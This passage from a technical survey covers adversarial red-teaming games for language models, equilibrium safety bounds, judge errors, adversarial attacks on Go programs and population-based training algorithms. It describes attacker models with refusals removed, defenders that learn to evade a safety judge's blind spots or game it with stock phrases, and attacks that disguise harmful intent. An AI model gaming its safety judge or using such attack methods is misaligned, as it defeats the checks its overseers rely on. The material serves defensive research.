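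The separate models avoid a tension in Self-RedTeam, where training the defender to refuse harmful requests may also make the same model less willing to attack. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which is that a model is not a safe defender if it writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions. Their system, AdvGame, also uses separate models, and its Llama attacker has had its refusals removed.

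Removing an attacker model's refusals or fine-tuning it on attacks expands the set of attacks it can find, but does not make that set complete. Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC's attacker learned to combine strategies in ways absent from its training examples. They also acknowledge that its exploration depends heavily on the initial fine-tuning and the model's capacity. A defender that stops losing to this attacker may therefore have reached only a resource-bounded equilibrium.

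In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, X-Teaming broke the original model on 94.9% of harmful requests, the Self-RedTeam version on 89.9% and the MAGIC version on 85.4%. A request counted as broken if any of ten attack strategies worked. Individual attacks worked 50.7% of the time against the original model, 50.4% against the Self-RedTeam version and 43.0% against the MAGIC version.

It is unclear how much of MAGIC's advantage comes from separating the models, because it also has a different judge and a specially prepared attacker. The experiments with simplified versions of MAGIC are easier to interpret:

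| Training of the attacker | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, then trained in the game | 19.8% | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuned, then frozen | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| No initial fine-tuning | 8.0% | 88.8% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the full system than against the other two, but it also answered the most harmless requests. Training the attacker therefore improved the balance between safety and usefulness rather than minimizing successful attacks. One likely reason is that MAGIC's attacker also earns points when the defender refuses a harmless request.

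### What an equilibrium would guarantee

If a defender can always score 0 by refusing, it scores at least 0 on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. Liu and colleagues base their safety theorem on this, using an idealised game in which an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores at least 0.

Training can at best come close to an equilibrium, so the approximate version matters more. Suppose neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, and a refusal always scores 0. Let V be the defender's expected score, and let s(p) be its expected score when the attacker always sends prompt p.

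1. The defender can gain at most ε by refusing everything, so V ≥ −ε.
2. The attacker can gain at most ε by always sending p, so s(p) ≥ V − ε.
3. Therefore s(p) ≥ −2ε.

If unsafe replies score −1 and safe replies score 0, then s(p) is minus the probability of an unsafe reply. That probability is therefore at most 2ε for any prompt the attacker could choose, or 2% when ε = 0.01.

If a trained attacker cannot write a prompt p, its failure to find an improvement does not show that the defender replies safely to p. The defender could give an unsafe reply to p every time, and both players would still appear to be at equilibrium.

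The argument also needs an attacker that can send p in every game. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker starts from a given request and loses points if it changes the request's intent. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely requests, each attack must stay on the topic of its request, and only one request has an attack that works. Finding this attack would raise the attacker's average payoff by 0.001. The two models could therefore be at a 0.001-equilibrium even if the defender failed against this attack every time. With N equally likely requests, the bound on the probability of an unsafe reply weakens from 2ε to 2Nε.

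Wen and colleagues object that this theorem guarantees safety only on average. They are right if a model chooses its replies at random and safe replies can earn different scores. Suppose the equilibrium attacker always sends a prompt for which the best possible reply scores 0. On another prompt, the defender gives an unsafe reply scoring −1 half the time and an excellent reply scoring 1 the other half. The average there is also 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to a prompt it never receives. Liu and colleagues' proof avoids this case by treating the defender as if it had one fixed reply to each prompt.

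How much this matters depends on the scores. Let b be the highest possible score for a safe reply, and suppose the defender has a safe fallback that earns at least c on every prompt. The same three steps give s(p) ≥ c − 2ε. If the probability of an unsafe reply is q, the defender's expected score is at most b − q(1 + b). Therefore

q ≤ (b − c + 2ε) / (1 + b).

With ε = 0.01, the bound varies widely:

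| Highest score for a safe reply | Score of the fallback | Maximum probability of an unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 51% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

A designer can therefore get a strong guarantee by giving the fallback the same score as the best safe reply. Self-RedTeam's actual rewards come close to this, because correctly refusing a harmful prompt earns the maximum. Refusing everything loses points, so the fallback must refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones. Liu and colleagues' proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but their appendix excludes defenders that refuse harmless requests. The proof still works if the allowed defenders include one with a suitable safe reply to every prompt.

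The subgame perfect equilibrium that Wen and colleagues use rules out even occasional unsafe replies if every prompt has a safe fallback. In the approximate version, if the defender's expected score is within ε of the best possible on every prompt, the probability of an unsafe reply is at most ε.

However, this argument doesn't depend on the attacker. The theorem assumes that the defender replies optimally to all prompts, including those no attacker has written, which is close to assuming that the defender is safe. MAGIC trains its defender only on the prompts its attacker produces. Whether the defender replies well to other prompts depends on how well it generalises, which neither theorem covers.

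### When the judge is wrong

These bounds limit only replies that the judge scores as unsafe, so an equilibrium can include harmful replies that the judge mistakes for safe ones. Training makes such mistakes more common when they increase a model's reward. Suppose a judge catches 99% of harmful replies in an ordinary test and misses only those in an unusual style. A defender rewarded for answering could drift towards this style until the judge misses most of its harmful replies. An attacker can likewise learn to draw out harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags.

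In GRTS, Ma and colleagues trained one judge on 300,000 examples and another on 30,000. The second overfitted, learning peculiarities of its examples instead of general signs of harm. It gave much more extreme scores, which made training less stable and mode collapse considerably worse. The collapse may have worsened partly because a diversity bonus of fixed size counts for less next to extreme scores, but the paper does not test this explanation.

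The better judge had flaws too. It consistently gave high rewards to defenders that opened with a stock phrase and then refused. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals with a list of typical words, but the defender refused in many ways that the list did not cover. In another test, their judge scored several political news headlines as highly harmful, while Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, did not flag them.

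This disagreement also affects GRTS's results against outside models. In the third round of dialogue, one GRTS attacker succeeded 56% of the time against OpenChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 19% for an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Both figures come from the judge used to train the attackers, so the GRTS attacker may be better at drawing out harmful replies, replies that this judge in particular rates as harmful, or both.

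Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam with other judges. They trained a model with the classifier Qwen3Guard instead of WildGuard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures even when WildGuard scored the replies. Scores from a separate HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o also improved on attacks from outside the game. This is good evidence that the model did not just learn the mistakes of one classifier. They also cite benchmarks with predefined labels, but those labels only specify which prompts are harmful, so a classifier still has to classify each reply as a refusal or as harmful.

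A comparison within Wen and colleagues' results suggests that judges can still share blind spots. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a harmful reply to plain HarmBench requests, according to two judges:

| Defender | Qwen3Guard | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The two judges gave similar results for the original model, but GPT-4o labeled far more of the trained models' replies as harmful than the classifier did. This gap is what one would expect if the defenders had exploited a weakness in the classifier, but it does not prove that they did, because the two tests may have used different settings. Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard, a different classifier, so this explanation would apply to it only if both classifiers had the same weakness. MAGIC ranks as the safest under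 both judges, but the measured benefit of training differs greatly between them.

Mislabeling the prompt can be as harmful as mislabeling the reply. Self-RedTeam bases its refusal reward on the label of the rewritten prompt. If an attack hides its harmful purpose from the classifier, the defender loses points for refusing it. The attacker also loses points because the prompt no longer seems to match the original request. Training can therefore discourage the disguised attacks that the defender most needs to train on.

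MAGIC bases the refusal reward on the original request instead. This avoids the problem, but if the attacker turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the defender loses points for answering it, so the attacker can improve its score without attacking at all. AdvGame addresses this by adding a judge that checks whether each attack keeps the original meaning. An attack that fails the check cannot win a comparison. Such a check may still be imperfect. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker alone, the share of its rewrites that preserved the original intent fell to about 60%, even though the attacker lost points for changing the intent.

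### Extra rewards and games that are not zero-sum

Liu and colleagues argue that the points for correct formatting and preserved intent act as penalties for breaking rules, so the game still approximates a zero-sum game restricted to valid strategies. Under this reading, their safety guarantee covers only attackers that use valid strategies.

The effect on the bound is easy to calculate if only the attacker receives extra points, between −B and B. Switching to a prompt p can cost it up to 2B in extra points, so it may leave p unused even if p would lower the defender's score. The earlier bound becomes

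s(p) ≥ −2ε − 2B.

With ε = 0.01 and B = 0.1, the expected score on some prompts could be as low as −0.22 instead of −0.02. The original bound of −2ε still holds for any prompt that earns the maximum number of extra points, because the attacker loses no extra points by switching to it. The weaker bound applies to invalid prompts, such as badly formatted ones, which a real attacker can still send.

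Paulus and colleagues argue that a strictly zero-sum game can be a mistake. In a zero-sum version of AdvGame, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good refusal, and so might never learn to draw out harmful answers. They therefore reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. The defender is rewarded for the opposite behavior in each case, so gibberish is bad for both players.

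AdvGame's judge compares two replies instead of scoring each one, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparing than at scoring. Paulus and colleagues expect this to leave fewer ways to exploit the judge. They report that the resulting defender was more helpful and harder to attack than the original model.

They also prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium, even though it is not zero-sum. The game penalizes both players for drifting from their original models, so the defender has a single best distribution of replies to each prompt. Given those replies, the attacker also has a single best strategy. The proof assumes that a player can adjust its replies to each prompt independently, which a neural network with shared parameters cannot do.

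A unique equilibrium can still be unsafe, because a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its original behaviour, including its unsafe replies. With a penalty of strength β, the best probability for each reply is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the original model gives an unsafe reply half the time, and a safe reply earns 1 more in reward than an unsafe one. At equilibrium, the unsafe reply has a probability of about 0.005% if β = 0.1, and about 12% if β = 0.5.

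 The system in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives both models frequent feedback through several separate reward signals and trains them in stages.

Wallace and colleagues applied the idea at a much larger scale in GPT-Red, using about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. One attacker trains against a varied group of defenders that learn at the same time, so it has to find each defender's weaknesses instead of memorising those of one. Before submitting an attack, it can test drafts on the defender and revise them. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising drafts in this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts.

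GPT-Red also enforces its rules more strictly than a small bonus would, because an invalid attack earns nothing. Programs and language models check whether a real attacker could have made the proposed change. Without this check, the attacker might win by altering parts of the simulation that no outsider could reach. The trained attacker found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in settings it had not trained on. OpenAI has used successive versions of it to train its production models since GPT-5.2, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Although the attacker faces many defenders, each defender trains mainly against this one line of attackers and may stay vulnerable to attacks that these attackers cannot find.

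## Measuring exploitability with an imperfect attacker

Developers can train or prompt a new attacker against the finished defender to look for attacks that training missed. If the attacker finds a reply r to the defender's strategy y, the payoff of r gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible reply earns at least as much. A failed search gives no upper bound, because the attacker may have missed a winning reply.

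An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability. Suppose a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players swap sides after every game, so the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of its games earns 0.94 per game, so the defender's individual exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. An attacker that wins 20% of its games earns −0.6 per game. This reveals no weakness, because a copy of the defender would win half its games and earn 0.

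Even the lower bound depends on correct scores. The rules of Go determine who has won, but a red-teaming judge may mark harmless replies as unsafe, so evaluators need to check the successes they report.

### Four measures of exploitability

The table ranks four common measures, starting with the one that can find the most.

| Measure | Opponents it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Every strategy in the game | Nothing, but it is feasible only in small games |
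| Freshly trained attacker | Those its training can produce | Attacks outside its reachable set or beyond its budget |
| Worst opponent in a fixed test population | Those chosen before the test | Any weakness that none of them happens to exploit |
| Worst opponent in the algorithm's own population | Those found during training | Every attack that the oracle failed to find |

Computing an exact best response is feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. According to *Approximate exploitability*, it is infeasible in the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, and in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

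Only the top place in this ranking is guaranteed. A newly trained attacker can do worse than an opponent from a fixed list if its training goes badly. Every measure is a lower bound, so evaluators can use several and keep the highest result. Before doing so, they need to repeat the highest-scoring attack on new matches to remove the effect of luck.

The two population measures take little compute because the opponents already exist. Hennes and colleagues measured the worst losses of their code-writing oracles in Leduc poker against a fixed test population, and the exploitability reported for GRTS seems to be measured only against models in its own population.

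A learned attacker also becomes a weaker test if the defender trains against it. *ApproxED* (2023) describes two methods for games with a continuous range of actions. Both adjust the players' strategies to reduce what learned best responses can gain, and they outperformed earlier methods in the paper's experiments. But a low gain may only mean that the strategies have adapted to those responses. Training a new attacker against the final strategies would be a better test.

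### Comparing a learned attacker with exact answers

*Approximate exploitability* trains an attacker that also searches ahead during play. The defender's policy stays fixed, and the attacker can query it. Before each move, the attacker simulates possible continuations, using the defender's policy to predict replies and a neural network to estimate the value of the resulting positions. In poker, it also calculates how likely each hidden hand is, given the defender's policy and earlier actions.

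The researchers first tested this attacker where the best-response payoff was known or easy to bound:

| Defender | Share of the best-response payoff found |
|---|---|
| Random play in Leduc poker | 98% |
| Random play in limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Always raising in no-limit Texas hold'em | 77% |
| Approximate equilibrium strategies in seven small games | 94.9% to 99.9% |

The 77% may be too low, because its denominator is an upper estimate of the best-response payoff. In limit hold'em, an older method, local best response, earned only 65% of what a best response earns against random play. That method searches a short way ahead and then estimates the outcome with a simple hand-written rule.

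The older method won much more than the learned attacker against Slumbot, a strong no-limit poker program, but only when researchers restricted when it could bet. Without that restriction, it won 522 or 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand, depending on which bet sizes it could use, while the learned attacker won 1,259. When the older method could only check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won 4,020 and 3,763. A player who folds every hand loses only 750 on average. The learned attacker faced a reconstruction of Slumbot instead of the original, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result varied several-fold with the design of the attacker, and the highest figure is still only a lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability.

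Success in small games also did not carry over to strong Go programs at first. The learned attacker won every game against random play in Go, but only about 20% and 40% of games against two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Both rates are below half, so neither revealed a weakness. The attacker found the weakness that was already there only after the researchers changed its training, starting it against a version that barely searched ahead and gradually increasing the search to 800 simulations per move. This raised the win rate to around 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives the results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations.

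### Beating superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had trained against itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single V100 GPU. It chooses moves with a neural network and a tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits per move. The attackers could query the network but not read its parameters, and during games they could only place stones or pass.

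The first attacker trained for 20.4 GPU days, using 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. After Wang and colleagues added a rule to prevent this, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

But a new attacker trained against the repaired program found a different weakness. Its training took 2,223 GPU days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

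| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo had the passing rule in the first two tests but not in the last two. A measured win rate of 72% over 50 games is consistent with a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

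The attacker plays Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, so a test population of strong players would probably not include anything like it. Although Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of either weakness. A Go expert on the team later learned the ring attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

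### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, after which it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games against it using 100,000 visits. The attacker won these games with a slightly different ring attack.

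Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others:

- **Prepared positions:** KataGo continued to train on positions from known attacks, and its developers added new ones as people found them.
- **Repeated attack and defence:** Tseng and colleagues trained a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender, for nine rounds.
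- **A different network:** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, and trained it from scratch.

They then trained new attackers against each repaired program:

| Repaired program | New attacker | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
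| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer network | Ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of its own research. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions. This attacker used only 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

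None of the repaired programs withstood newly trained attackers. The defender from the ninth round shows that testing against an algorithm's own population can badly understate exploitability. It lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the separately trained attacker beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. That attacker learned a ring attack using less than 5% of the defender's computation and without ever playing the defenders from earlier rounds.

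Using only one new attacker would also have been misleading, because it could have suggested that more search had solved the problem. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 visits, but the attacker from the last round won 42% at 65,536 visits, after using 26% as much computation as the defender. Three defenders from earlier rounds had also seemed hard to beat. The last attacker could beat every defender in the series, so Tseng and colleagues concluded that the attackers trained against those three had become stuck.

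The repairs did make attacks more difficult, especially when the defender searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the ring. Humans can easily handle the differences between these variations, but the programs did not learn to generalise across them.

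Both research groups suggest that methods that use populations of strategies, such as PSRO, may do better than ordinary self-play. PSRO would still need an oracle that can find the ring attack. KataGo's self-play never found it on its own, and the successful attackers had to be trained specifically to beat KataGo.

### Language models and adapting attackers

Language-model defences have shown the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in October 2025 on attacks against twelve published defences. Many of the original evaluations had found near-zero attack success, but attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

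A large number of attempts does not make up for an attacker that cannot adapt. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), about 50,000 attempts with fixed attacks had a confirmed success rate of at most 0.2%. The table shows the results of two stronger kinds of attack on Anthropic's Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1:

| Attack | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.42% | 7.63% |
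| Search over many attempts | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Search succeeded about twelve times as often as a single attempt against Fable 5, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1. The two attacks work differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of budget. Still, testing Fable 5 only with single attempts would have made it look much safer than it was against a more persistent attacker.

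Some of the difference between the models comes from how often they refuse. Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Among answered prompts, the search succeeded 12.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.7% against Fable 5. These rates help explain the difference, but the unadjusted rates are closer to exploitability because a refusal also stops an attack.

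Paulus and colleagues compared their AdvGame defender with Self-RedTeam under several attackers. The table shows attack success rates for versions of a Qwen model:

| Attacker | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |
| First outside attacker, readable prompts | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Second outside attacker, readable prompts | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
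| Third outside attacker, prompts need not be readable | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame, which was designed mainly to resist readable prompts, was far harder to attack with them than Self-RedTeam was. The third outside attacker succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame than against Self-RedTeam, though the difference of 1.9 percentage points could be due to chance. This attacker also found more than twice as many successful attacks on the AdvGame defender as AdvGame's own attacker did, so evaluators who used only the attacker from training would have greatly underestimated the defender's exploitability.

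### What to report

An attack success rate means little without the attacker's budget, which includes the number of attempts, the computation for training and for each attack, and any human effort spent on tuning. Access matters too, because an attacker that can query the defender freely has an advantage over one that sees only a few replies. Wang and colleagues report computation alongside win rates partly to rule out the trivial attack of training a better Go program for longer than KataGo was trained. Tseng and colleagues also ask how much computation an attacker needs, and whether the defender can overcome an attack by searching more.

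A curve of the attacker's success against its budget is more informative than a single number. *Approximate exploitability* compared two Leduc poker strategies with almost the same exact exploitability, 1.00 and 1.01. One always folded, and the other came from seven steps of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The attacker needed more training to exploit the second. The final numbers alone would not have shown this difference, which matters if real attackers have limited budgets.

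The test should include at least one attacker that was not used to train the defender. Changing only the random start may not be enough, since attackers with the same model, prompt and training method can miss the same weaknesses. The separately trained Go attacker started from an early version of an older attacker so that it would explore more freely, but it still found another variation of the ring.

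Calibration gives some idea of how much an attacker misses. To calibrate a language-model oracle, a user could choose a game with a computable best response, such as Leduc poker, and take opponent mixtures from the later rounds of double oracle. They could then ask the model for a reply to each mixture and compare the reply's payoff with that of the exact best response. The largest shortfall matters most because double oracle's guarantee depends on the worst error.

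The shortfall should be reported in units of payoff as well as a percentage. If a mixture is exploitable by 0.02 and the oracle's reply gains 0.01, the oracle has found only half of the possible gain, but its reply earns within 0.01 of the best response's payoff. Percentages become unstable near equilibrium because the possible gain is close to zero.

*Approximate exploitability* provides this kind of calibration for an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Experiments with language models provide parts of it. In small games, Kempinski and colleagues measured the exact exploitability of the mixtures their loops produced, but not of each reply. Hennes and colleagues scored their Leduc poker programs against fixed opponents but did not compare them with exact best responses.

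Even a good calibration may not transfer to a harder task, as the learned attacker's early results against AlphaZero show. For red-teaming, developers could train a known weakness into a chatbot and record how many attempts the attacker needs to find it. If the attacker fails, it misses at least some weaknesses of that kind, but finding the planted weakness would not show that it can find natural ones, which may be rarer or less obvious.

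### When the ranking of defences can be wrong

Measured exploitability can still be useful for choosing between defences, as Oliehoek and colleagues argue for the case where attackers have equal resources. If the same attacker gains 0.02 against defence A and 0.10 against defence B, A seems the better choice even if both numbers are too low.

The ranking is correct if the attacker misses about the same amount against both defences. More precisely, let a and b be the measured values, with a below b, and let m_A and m_B be the amounts that the attacker misses. The true values are a + m_A and b + m_B, so A is really less exploitable if

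m_A − m_B < b − a.

In the example, the ranking is wrong if the test underestimates A's exploitability by over 0.08 more than it underestimates B's. This is most likely when A has trained against similar attacks and B has not. Such training removes the weaknesses the test can find but may leave others in place. A's measured exploitability then falls much further than its true exploitability.

The ranking can also change with the attacker's budget. Suppose defence A always fails on 4% of harmful requests and never on the rest, while defence B fails on every request with a probability of 1% per attempt. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds:

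| Attempts per request | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4% | 63% |

B looks four times as safe as A when the attacker gets one attempt, but A is safer with five or more attempts. A developer who expects persistent attackers would therefore choose the wrong defence if a report gave only the single-attempt rate.

Something similar happened in Go. At 256 visits, the separately trained attacker needed less computation to learn to beat the ninth-round defender than the original attacker had needed for the unrepaired KataGo. By that measure alone, nine rounds of training had made the program easier to attack. At 4,096 visits, the repaired program was harder to beat. The new attacker won 4% of games against it, while the original attacker won 97% against the unrepaired program.

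Direct matches between two programs are not a reliable substitute for testing each against an attacker. One AlphaZero version won only 23% of its games against the other, but lost fewer games to the learned attacker, 20% compared with 40%. However, the 20% and 40% loss rates came from the early attacker, which had not yet found a weakness in either version, so they are also weak evidence of which version is less exploitable.

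## Algorithms that ask less of the oracle

The researchers who attacked KataGo suggested PSRO as a possible remedy, but PSRO can become more exploitable from one round to the next, may need a very large population, and requires a new best response every round. Newer algorithms reduce these problems, and some don't need best responses at all. They make better use of the strategies a search finds, but they can't add a strategy the search never reaches.

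### Anytime double oracle

In the earlier three-strategy game, plain double oracle raises exploitability from 2 to 4 before it falls to 0. Anytime double oracle prevents this rise by solving a separate game for each player (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024, *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*). In the row player's game, the row player may mix only the rows found so far, while the column player may use every column. The row player's solution is the mixture of known rows with the highest worst-case payoff.

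In the second round, the row player knows rows 1 and 2. If the player chooses row 1 with probability p, the average payoffs are:

| Column played | Row player's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Column 1 | 1 − p |
| Column 2 | −p |
| Column 3 | −2(1 − p) |

The row player's worst-case payoff is highest at p = ⅔, where columns 2 and 3 both give the row player −⅔. The column player's highest worst-case payoff is also −⅔, so exploitability is 4/3. Over the three rounds, exploitability falls from 2 to 4/3 to 0. It can never rise, because each list contains all the earlier strategies, so the previous mixture remains available.

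At p = ⅔, columns 2 and 3 are tied as best responses, and column 2 is already on the column player's list. If the oracle returned column 2, it would add nothing, and the algorithm would stay at 4/3. The algorithm therefore adds a new best response whenever one exists. McAleer and colleagues warn that a learned oracle may have difficulty finding one, and suggest rewarding it for diversity.

The guarantee also depends on the opponent's oracle. Suppose neither player's oracle can find the third strategy. The row player then considers only columns 1 and 2, and row 2 looks safest because it never loses to either. Both players end up using their second strategy, with a true exploitability of 4 and a measured exploitability of 0, just as in plain double oracle. If the search finds no new attacks while choosing the mixture, the two algorithms choose the same mixtures and there is no extra protection.

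Large games have too many opponent strategies to solve exactly, so Anytime PSRO trains one opposing policy continuously and adjusts the player's mixture against it with a low-regret method such as multiplicative weights. Let r be the player's average regret and e the average amount by which the opposing policy falls short of a best response. By the earlier regret argument, the resulting mixture's worst-case payoff is at most r + e below the best that the population allows. If the same limit holds for both players, exploitability can rise by at most 2(r + e) between rounds. With r = 0.02 and e = 0.2, the maximum rise is 0.44, but e is unknown for a language-model attacker.

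In experiments with learned replies, anytime PSRO did better than PSRO on Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids. On Leduc poker it performed about as well as PSRO, and its exploitability fluctuated much less. In a tiny version of Battleship its exploitability fluctuated more than PSRO's, perhaps because the rounds were too short for the mixture to settle. McAleer and colleagues also tested PSRO with a rule of keeping the least exploitable mixture so far, which did only slightly worse than anytime PSRO. This rule is easier to add to an existing system, but it requires a reliable way to tell which mixture is least exploitable.

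### Adding mixed policies

Anytime double oracle may still need a very large population, because it adds only pure strategies. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had 51 options in a circle, and each option beat the one before it, lost to the one after it and drew with the rest. The only equilibrium is to play all 51 equally often, so the algorithm would have to find every option. One policy that mixed them equally would be enough.

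Finding the ideal mixed policy is as hard as solving the game, so McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Play PSRO*, train a rough approximation. In each round, the algorithm does the following for each player:

1. Create a new policy and give it the same initial weight as each policy in the population.
2. Train an opposing policy towards a best response to the current mixture, which includes the new policy.
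3. Train the new policy towards a best response to that opposing policy.
4. Adjust the weights of the mixture with a low-regret method, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the round ends.
5. Add the new policy's average over the round to the player's population, along with the best response trained against the other player's mixture.

At any moment, the new policy is close to a pure reply to the latest attack. Its average over the round combines replies to many attacks, much as in fictitious play. To play the average, one can save copies of the policy during training and pick one at random for each game.

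Self-play PSRO had lower exploitability than PSRO and anytime PSRO on Leduc poker, a small version of Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors, with a large advantage from the first round. In many games it needed only a few rounds. It uses no more games than anytime PSRO, though training the extra policy takes more computation. Both the averaging and the anytime rule helped. When McAleer and colleagues replaced the anytime rule with the ordinary restricted equilibrium, exploitability sometimes rose sharply in Battleship and repeated rock-paper-scissors.

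Despite its early advantage, self-play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than anytime PSRO, because the weights are harder to learn while one of the policies is still changing. Self-play PSRO's developers suggest switching to anytime PSRO after some rounds but have no principled rule for when to switch. Another weakness is that the new policy learns to answer only the attacks that the opposing policy finds.

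### Choosing additions by their effect on the population

The reply that earns the most against the current mixture may not be the one the population needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, therefore compare several possible additions. They judge a population by its population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of its policies can achieve. Each round of their algorithm, Global PSRO, has two phases:

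- **Exploration:** The algorithm takes one mixture from an ordinary solver and draws others at random. It trains a reply to each of them, using a single neural network that receives the mixture as an input.
- **Selection:** The algorithm estimates what the population exploitability would be after adding each reply. It adds the reply with the lowest estimate, along with the attack that the estimation procedure found against the enlarged population.

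The paper proves that the extra information can matter a great deal. For any solver that uses only the payoffs between known policies, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to collect all N. Global PSRO can solve some of these games much faster. If the equilibrium uses S strategies and the algorithm compares K replies per round, the expected number of added strategies is at most

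min{2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)^(K−1)), N − 1},

where c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the game. With N = 100, S = 3 and K = 20, the bound is about 9 if c = 0.1, but the full 99 if c = 0.001. The proof assumes a perfect oracle.

Global PSRO is still slow in some games, because it can choose only among best responses to mixtures of known strategies. In Zhang and Sandholm's bigger-number game, no such best response is more than one above the highest known number. Global PSRO adds two strategies per round, so it can raise the highest number by at most two. If the numbers have 20 binary digits, it would need more than half a million rounds to get from 0 to the equilibrium.

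The measured gains are substantial in larger games. The table shows estimated population exploitability on 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over the two players. NeuPL, the strongest competitor at the end of training, represents the whole population with one network.

| Algorithm | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO with restricted equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
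| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| NeuPL with its best solver | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |

The step counts include the training that Global PSRO needs to compare candidates. Choosing among the same candidates at random did much worse, so the gain doesn't come only from having more of them. On Kuhn poker, a very small game, ordinary PSRO was as good or slightly better. Zhang and colleagues estimated these Goofspiel results using learned replies, so the true values may differ.

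A language-model version would need a good attacker for selection as well as exploration. If the attacker misses a weakness in one candidate population but finds a similar weakness in another, the algorithm may choose the wrong population.

### Training without best responses

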